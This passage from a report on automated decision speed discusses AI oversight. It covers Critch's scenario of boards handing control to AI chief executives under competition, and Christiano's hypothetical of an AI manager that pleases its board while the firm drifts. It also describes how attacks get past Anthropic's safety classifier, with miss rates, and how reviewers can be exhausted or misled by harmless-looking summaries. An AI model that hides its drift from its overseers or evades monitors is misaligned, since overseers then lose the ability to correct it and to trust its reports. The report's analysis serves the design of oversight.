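Critch tells other versions in which software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate too. They end the same way, because competition to produce more keeps pushing out whoever is slow. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which carries on even if one member wanders off. On this view, correcting a single company or AI system would not be enough; people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

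In the discussion after the essay, Critch explained how the boards would lose control. At first, each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the system's course. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board goes ahead because its rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down. This is the situation in the table, with meetings in place of approvals.

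Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, found this hard to believe. He asked why an AI manager that was really trying to serve its board wouldn't explain to the directors where the company was heading. He argued that a system is badly misaligned if it keeps its board happy with each decision while the company drifts away from what the board wants. The story would then be about AI systems that fail their owners, a problem researchers already know they have to solve. Competition would matter mainly because it led companies to use such systems too early.

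Christiano also doubted that companies would have to give up human aims to survive. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one owner reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people's needs. He estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, her share would fall by only about 31 percent, which strengthens his point, and she would be nearly 7,000 times richer than when she started.

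That calculation covers money spent on people, but Critch's boards are worried about losing time. Suppose regular meetings halved a company's growth rate. It would grow only 100-fold while the rest of the economy grew 10,000-fold, so its share would fall by 99 percent. If the meetings cut its growth rate by 4 percent, the loss would be about as small as in Christiano's example. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much a useful check slows a company down, which neither of them measured.

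Critch shows that boards could each make a defensible choice and together end up with less control than any of them wanted, even without a malicious AI system or a foolish director. But his story doesn't establish that firms will face such strong pressure in most markets, and human extinction would require many further failures, including by governments. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, competing societies would give up control in this way until humanity died out, but this was a personal judgement.

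Christiano's objection makes the extreme ending much less plausible if AI managers are honest and capable, because they could warn boards, investors and governments long before the damage became irreversible. The objection is weaker against the earlier steps, because a warning doesn't change the figures in the table. Two firms can know that they would both be better off with the check and still drop it. To keep it, they would need an agreement or a law that bound them both, and competition authorities tend to be suspicious of rivals who agree to slow down.

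### Overseeing without approving everything

People can approve plans instead of individual actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. A plan is easier to judge because it explains the purpose of many actions at once, and one decision covers them all. Users may also reject plans over taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions. And an agent may depart from its plan after a person approves it.

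A firm can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum refund of $50. Software can enforce these at any speed without waiting for a person. But someone has to foresee what could go wrong. An agent that approved 2,000 refunds of $49 in an hour would stay within the limit and still give away $98,000. The firm would also need to cap the hourly total, and would have to raise that cap before a product recall, when thousands of refunds might be correct.

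Checking a random sample of decisions can reveal problems that no one foresaw and is a good way to measure how often agents go wrong, but it is a poor way to stop a rare fault quickly. Suppose reviewers check 40 randomly chosen decisions an hour, and a new fault spoils 1 percent of decisions. They have a 33 percent chance of finding a bad one in the first hour, and need about 300 checks, or seven and a half hours, to have a 95 percent chance. The number of checks needed is the same whether the agents make 2,000 decisions an hour or 20,000, but in that time the slower agents would make 150 bad decisions and the faster ones 1,500.

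Reviewing exceptions puts people's time where trouble seems most likely. An agent might refer a decision to a person when it is unsure or when the action can't be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon Web Services lets a person either confirm an action or take back control and change its details first. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests it can recognize to some extent when it needs help. But an agent won't ask for help when it is confidently wrong. Exceptions can also arrive all at once, as Waymo's requests for remote assistance did during the San Francisco power cut. AI-written code awaiting review can build up in the same way.

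Other AI systems can also monitor decisions. They can check every one and don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. An opinion article on the legal site Mondaq recommends this arrangement for the most complex and consequential agents, with people supervising the AI systems that do the checking. Its writer used to advise firms always to keep a human in the loop, but now considers that impossible for such agents.

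AI monitors can share the weaknesses of the systems they watch. If two monitors each miss 11 percent of dangerous actions, only about 1.2 percent get past both when their errors are independent, but 11 percent still get through when both miss the same actions. Project Vend's AI manager was a mild example of shared weaknesses, since it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised.

Attackers can also look for a monitor's blind spots. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Attackers can target human reviewers too. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates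 attempts to tire reviewers out or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

People still have to decide what a monitor should block and what should happen after it does. Claude Code returns to manual approvals if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This hands control to a person just when something unusual may be happening, so it works only if that person is available and understands what the agent was trying to do.

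### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs. The law doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, so a firm could keep its overseers "on the loop", monitoring the system and intervening when needed.

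In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, many business agents may not be covered. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system counts as high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Employment is another, so a café's agent would normally be covered if it screened job applicants, but probably not if it only set the price of coffee.

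The EU proposed the Act in April 2021, before AI agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They add that regulators who check in only occasionally lack the tools to supervise agents and step in when necessary.

A legal right to override decisions is also of little use if the overseer can't tell which of the last 10,000 to override. Green proposes requiring government agencies to produce evidence that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it, and letting the public review that evidence. A firm could hold itself to a similar standard by slipping a few harmful decisions, with their effects disabled, into its reviewers' queue each week and counting how many they catch.

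## Which limits on machine speed have worked?

Exchanges and governments have limited automated decisions with mixed results. Trading halts and automatic checks can contain a fault, though a badly designed halt may make a fall in prices worse. Auctions that ignore tiny differences in speed should end wasteful races to trade first, but the case for them is still mostly theoretical. Rules on petrol pricing have steadied prices but haven't reliably lowered them. A court found one platform in breach of contract for reversing its customers' trades.

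### Stopping when something goes wrong

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a price or a loss crosses a set limit. Financial markets combine several limits of this kind.

| Limit | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | A share index falls by a set percentage | Stops trading in all shares |
| Price band | An order would trade too far from a share's recent price | Blocks the trade and may pause trading in that share |
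| Pre-trade check | A firm's program sends an order that is too large or badly priced | Blocks the order before it reaches the exchange |
| Kill switch | A person or a program detects a fault | Cancels the firm's open orders and stops new ones |

Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, explains that American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987. The rules in force in 2010 did not stop that year's Flash Crash. A 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index would have halted trading for half an hour, but only before 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at 2:32. The index lost almost a tenth of its value, and shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $40 to one cent.

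Regulators responded by requiring a pause in trading for any individual share that moved more than 10 percent in five minutes, a rule that would have stopped trading in Accenture at about $36. They also lowered the threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7 percent fall in a day. Price bands later replaced the single-share pauses. Each band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

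The original halts gave frightened people time to think. Chesterman points out that trading programs don't have this problem, and that the New York Stock Exchange now says halts are meant to give investors time to take in information. A halt should therefore help most when slow buyers need a few minutes to recognise a bargain. It would help less if the buyers were programs using the same model, because they would probably reach the same conclusion after the pause.

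A halt can also encourage people to sell before it begins. Suppose the market has fallen 6 percent, a halt starts at 7 percent, and an investor needs cash today. Selling immediately costs her $2,000. Waiting carries a 30 percent chance that the halt will stop her from selling and cost her $10,000, an expected loss of $3,000. She therefore sells immediately, which pushes the market closer to the 7 percent threshold. Mannix (2013), in *Public Interest Comment on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission’s Concept Release*, similarly warned that circuit breakers can create new opportunities to race, though he offered no data.

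China may have seen such a rush in January 2016. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rules after four trading days. In March 2020, American shares triggered a 7 percent halt four times but never reached the next limit, at 13 percent. The wider gap between the American limits may have helped, although the two episodes differed in many other ways.

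Pre-trade checks and kill switches affect only the firm with the fault. The SEC requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately. These safeguards work only if firms implement them properly. The SEC rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, and the SEC later fined the company for inadequate controls.

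Knight lost about $9 million a minute on average. At that pace, a program that stopped all trading after a $5 million loss would have acted within 34 seconds, while a person who took five minutes to find the switch would have let the loss reach about $44 million. Either way, Knight would still have owned the unwanted shares it had already bought, and their price could have kept falling.

### Removing the prize for being first

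A batch auction collects orders for a short time, about a tenth of a second in Budish and colleagues' proposal, and handles them together, so it doesn't matter which one arrived first. In the earlier example of a stale price, a market maker tries to cancel an offer at $100.01 while four rivals try to accept it, because news from Chicago has raised the shares' value to $100.10. An auction would change the outcome in two ways:

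- The cancellation has only to arrive before the auction closes. Suppose one rival reacts 10 microseconds sooner than the market maker. Its lead matters only if the auction closes within those 10 microseconds, which happens after about one jump in 10,000. With ten jumps a day, the rival would benefit about once every four years.
- If the market maker is too slow and several rivals get their orders in, they have to bid against each other. All of them know that the shares are worth $100.10, so a rival that offers $100.05 can expect another to offer more. The price rises almost to $100.10, and the market maker loses very little.

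Larger delays would still matter somewhat. A firm that received news from Chicago by cable, 2 milliseconds late, would be at a disadvantage after about 2 percent of jumps, compared with nearly all on a continuous exchange.

With auctions every tenth of a second, an ordinary investor would wait a twentieth of a second on average. But there is little direct evidence of what would happen if a large modern exchange switched from continuous trading to auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in 2020, adopting continuous trading after many years of holding auctions a few seconds apart.

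Some exchanges have tried a milder measure called a speed bump, which briefly delays incoming messages. If every message waits equally long, the fastest trader still comes first, so the delay is useful only if it treats messages differently. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but tracks prices on other exchanges without that delay. It can therefore update certain types of customer order before a fast trader's message arrives. This protects investors who use those order types, but not market makers that set their own prices.

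### Letting markets find their own pace

Mannix agrees that speed races waste money but doesn't want regulators to choose the best speed. He argues that a market can always become slightly faster at extra cost, so the best speed must be finite. He thinks exchanges should find it by offering different speeds and letting traders choose.

Mannix's clearest example of waste is from 1972. A helicopter pilot told him about being paid by a share trader to hover over a mining company's drilling rig in northern Canada and report the colour of the rock. Mannix calculated that the helicopter cost more per hour than the drill. The share price perhaps reflected the news a few days early, but the company couldn't start building a road to the site until the following summer, so knowing sooner could not have made the mine more productive.

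Computers make such races worse because their reaction times are consistent. Mannix illustrates this with the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants press a button for the right to answer. When IBM's computer Watson took part in 2011, its mechanical thumb reacted in 8 milliseconds, compared with about 190 for a young man responding to a light. A person who is 5 percent faster than another might win 60 races out of 100, but a computer with the same advantage would win all of them. A computer with little knowledge but a 4-millisecond thumb could beat Watson to the button every time.

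Mannix proposes delaying orders and cancellations by short, random times. If each message waited between zero and 100 milliseconds, a trader with a 10-microsecond lead over a rival would win about 50.01 percent of races instead of all of them, so the lead would hardly be worth paying for. Traders could choose between this slower market and a continuous one, as investors can already choose between mutual funds that trade once a day and similar funds that trade continuously.

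Unlike the batch auction, the random delay would still leave investors paying for the market maker's losses. With four rivals and one market maker, the market maker's cancellation would come first only one time in five. A rival might also send ten copies of its order to improve its chances, and firms would then compete on order volume instead of speed.

Voluntary slow markets also face a coordination problem. Mannix acknowledges that delaying one's own orders has no value unless others do the same, so a slow market needs many buyers and sellers to join at about the same time. Existing exchanges have little reason to help, since they earn money by renting out space close to their computers. Mannix had applied for patents on his system, so he had an interest in its success. He describes his paper as theoretical and leaves the testing to others.

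### When petrol stations may raise their prices

Austria and Western Australia have limited how often petrol stations change their prices, as MacKay and Weinstein (2022) describe in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*. Since 2009, Austrian stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, and since 2011 only at noon, but they may cut them at any time. Western Australia's stricter rule requires stations to tell the government by 2 p.m. what they will charge the next day and to keep that price for 24 hours from 6 a.m.

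The studies disagree about the effects. Two laboratory experiments predicted that the Austrian rule would raise prices. Dewenter and Heimeshoff later studied real prices and found that they fell in Austria and didn't change significantly in Western Australia. But Byrne and de Roos found that Western Australian stations' margins rose substantially after the rule took effect. Both systems also publish every station's price, which helps drivers compare prices but helps stations watch each other too.

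The noon rule gives stations a reason to set a high price at noon. Suppose a station sells 200 litres an hour with a margin of 10 cents a litre. If it sets its noon price 5 cents too low, it can't raise the price for 24 hours and gives up €240. If it sets the price too high, it can cut it at one o'clock. Even if nobody bought petrol in that hour, the station would lose only €20.

Germany adopted the Austrian model on 1 April 2026, after the war in Iran had pushed up fuel prices. Mediafax's *Germania limitează prețurile la benzină* reported that several economists expected stations to charge more at noon for this reason. According to Origo's *Németország intézkedése az embereken csattant* (2026), the average price of E10 petrol rose from about €2.10 to €2.18 a litre shortly after the rule began, and to about €2.25 within a week. The war makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from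 the rule.

Compliance was imperfect but easy to measure, because German stations must report each price change within five minutes. Shorouk News reported on an analysis by the price-comparison service Mehr-Tanken, which found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices outside the permitted time by 11 May. There were about 17,000 such increases, an average of one every 37 days per station across all 15,240. The operators denied breaking the rule deliberately.

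Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reported the government's first evaluation, which found that stations were changing prices only six or seven times a day. Prices had become steadier during the day but probably no lower. By September the rule was losing support. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) described an initiative against it by the state of Schleswig-Holstein, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the chamber representing the German states was discussing whether to abolish it. In December the government moved to limit prices directly. The News International's *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027* (2026) describes a three-month scheme that will cap stations' margins and set maximum prices.

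Germany's noon rule may have restricted the wrong kind of price change, because it still lets stations match each other's cuts immediately. Such matching probably explains the higher margins Assad and colleagues found. Western Australia's fixed daily price prevents it, since a station that undercuts its neighbours keeps its advantage until the next morning.

### Should other pricing programs face limits?

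MacKay and Weinstein would extend the idea to markets where pricing algorithms raise prices without collusion. They consider two rules. One would make all firms in a market set prices at the same time, perhaps once a day or once a week. The other would let firms change prices at any time but bar their algorithms from using rivals' prices.

They prefer the limit on timing because a regulator can check compliance from prices alone. To enforce a ban on using rivals' prices, the regulator would have to inspect each firm's program, and firms would have a strong incentive to cheat. The ban could also raise some prices, because a cautious firm that knew less about its market might charge more to be safe.

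In the earlier example of two shops, a common pricing time would lower the slow shop's price by about $5 and the fast shop's by about $1. But limiting how often shops can change prices also leaves them with outdated prices. A limit of one price a day would raise the automated shop's total cost from $4 to about $100 a day in the volatile market, and from 40 cents to about $1 in the steady one. MacKay and Weinstein suspect that a daily limit would do little harm for many consumer products, and these figures support that view where costs and demand are stable.

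Some changes in demand are predictable. MacKay and Weinstein suggest that a taxi app could publish a schedule each day or week, with higher fares at rush hour, as long as the fares didn't respond to rivals between updates. This would not help with unexpected changes in demand, such as those caused by a sudden storm.

They also answer the objection that limits would discourage innovation. In their view, a pricing program that merely transfers money from customers to sellers is "extractive innovation", which the law has no reason to encourage. This argument is fair for the part of a program that reacts to rivals, but the same software may also reduce waste, for example by discounting bread before it goes stale.

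A daily limit would do little to prevent collusion. By the formula given earlier, three equal firms can sustain high prices as long as they respond to a price cut within almost four years, so it makes no difference whether they respond in a minute or a day. The same is true of a suggestion Chesterman cites, to make online sellers wait 12 hours before adjusting their prices. MacKay and Weinstein reply that slower programs would have to punish price cuts with large, sudden changes that a regulator could easily see. But seeing a price war doesn't prove that anyone agreed to it.

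### Reversing a decision afterwards

A bad decision that nobody stops in time may still be cancelled afterward. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent above or below their level just before the fall. This helped people who had sold for almost nothing, but it created a new risk for buyers. A trader might buy a $40 share for $12 and resell it for $22. If the exchange then cancelled only her purchase, she would have to buy another share for $40 to deliver to her customer, and would lose $18 instead of making $10. Buyers who fear this may stay out of the market during a crash, when they are needed.

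A dispute between a cryptocurrency platform, Quoine, and a trading firm, B2C2, shows what can happen when a platform reverses trades on its own authority. It unfolded as follows:

1. Two other customers had borrowed the currency Ether from Quoine. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, a software error led the platform to buy Ether for them automatically, using their Bitcoin, in order to repay the loans.
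2. B2C2's program sold them the Ether for about 10 Bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. As the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) records, B2C2 received about 3,093 Bitcoin for 309 Ether, which were worth only about 12 Bitcoin.
3. The platform settled the trades automatically. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible, but Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the other customers had made them by mistake. This argument depends on whether the other side knew of the mistake, which is hard to judge when two programs make the contract. The majority of the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, and found no knowledge that would make the contracts invalid. Clifford Chance's *Singapore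 Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) reports that the court upheld the claim for breach of contract but rejected the claim for breach of trust.

The ruling doesn't prevent platforms from cancelling trades if their terms clearly allow it. European rules require stock exchanges to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases. The lesson for AI-run firms is to agree in advance which decisions can be reversed and for how long. A marketplace could let agents make contracts instantly but hold each payment for an hour. This wouldn't slow the agents' decisions, but sellers would wait longer for their money. Holding payment would also be less useful once a supplier had cut the cloth or shipped the flour.

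### Businesses without a common exchange

Most businesses don't trade through an exchange that could pause all of them at once, so pre-trade checks and kill switches are the easiest limits for them to adopt. A firm can apply both to its own agents without anyone else's cooperation. For example, a shop can block any order above $5,000 and suspend an agent after $10,000 of losses. Limits on speed races and on pricing need someone with authority over all the competitors, such as an online marketplace or a government.

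Chesterman doubts that a general slowdown would last. He accepts that it may be the only way to keep relying on rules designed for people, but argues that it could destroy much of the value of fast systems, and that computing power will keep growing anyway. He expects new rules and institutions to be necessary, with AI systems helping to enforce them. His objection is persuasive against a general slowdown but much weaker against targeted limits such as batch auctions, which don't restrict how fast computers run and remove only the reward for being slightly faster.

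Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose building controls into the markets where AI agents trade. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect personal assistants to haggle with each other faster and faster, in what they call high-frequency negotiation. Their system of oversight has three levels:

1. AI overseers watch transactions as they happen, enforce basic rules and flag anything unusual.
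2. Other automated systems examine the flagged cases and can temporarily freeze an account or a transaction.
3. Human experts review only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

The system also needs tamper-proof records that let investigators trace what went wrong. Agents would carry digital credentials that regulators could revoke, and the law might forbid trade with unregistered agents. Such records have some precedent in finance. Chesterman notes that Germany requires traders to mark orders generated by an algorithm and to identify the algorithm.

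Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested the system, and false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose agents make a million transactions a day and 100 are harmful. If the overseers catch 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the others, they flag 90 harmful transactions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Freezing them all would mostly punish innocent firms, and a frozen supplier could hold up its customers. The second level would have to clear most of these cases within minutes to avoid this disruption.

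Tomašev and colleagues also suggest keeping agent markets partly separate from the rest of the economy, for example by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. A crash among agents would then do less damage outside those markets. But no single firm can create this separation, because agents can move to a marketplace that doesn't restrict the exchange. They recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as managing a campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles.

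### Who pays for slowing down alone?

The cost of slowing down alone depends on why speed was useful. The earlier examples give three quite different results.

| Situation | Effect on the firm that slows down | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Prices become outdated in a volatile market | Costs rise from $4 to about $100 a day if it reprices daily | Prices follow costs and demand less closely |
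| The first of two firms to respond wins $1,000 a day | It loses its $500 a day to its rival | Little or none |
| One of two equally fast shops starts repricing weekly | Its profit rises by about $200 a week | They pay $71.43 or $67.86 instead of $66.67 |

A firm that drops out of a race bears nearly all of the loss, and the race continues if other rivals remain. In the pricing example, by contrast, the slower shop gains and its customers pay more. A regulator that persuaded only some shops to slow down could therefore raise prices, even though the same limit on every shop would lower them.

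A limit on machine speed puts a country's companies at less of a disadvantage if it covers every sale made in the country than if it covers those companies wherever they do business. Germany's noon rule applies to every petrol station in the country, whoever owns it, so no station loses customers to an exempt domestic rival. Only stations near the border compete with sellers outside the rule. If a country instead limited its own companies' AI agents everywhere, those companies would lose races abroad to foreign rivals, and foreign sellers could still use faster agents in that country.

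The speed of share trading is harder to limit because traders can send their orders to another exchange almost immediately. When the New York Stock Exchange was slower than its competitors, it lost most of its market share. If only one country introduced batch auctions, it might keep investors who valued the lower trading costs, but its exchanges could lose the fees that fast traders pay. If the same shares traded continuously abroad, the race to trade on stale prices could continue there.
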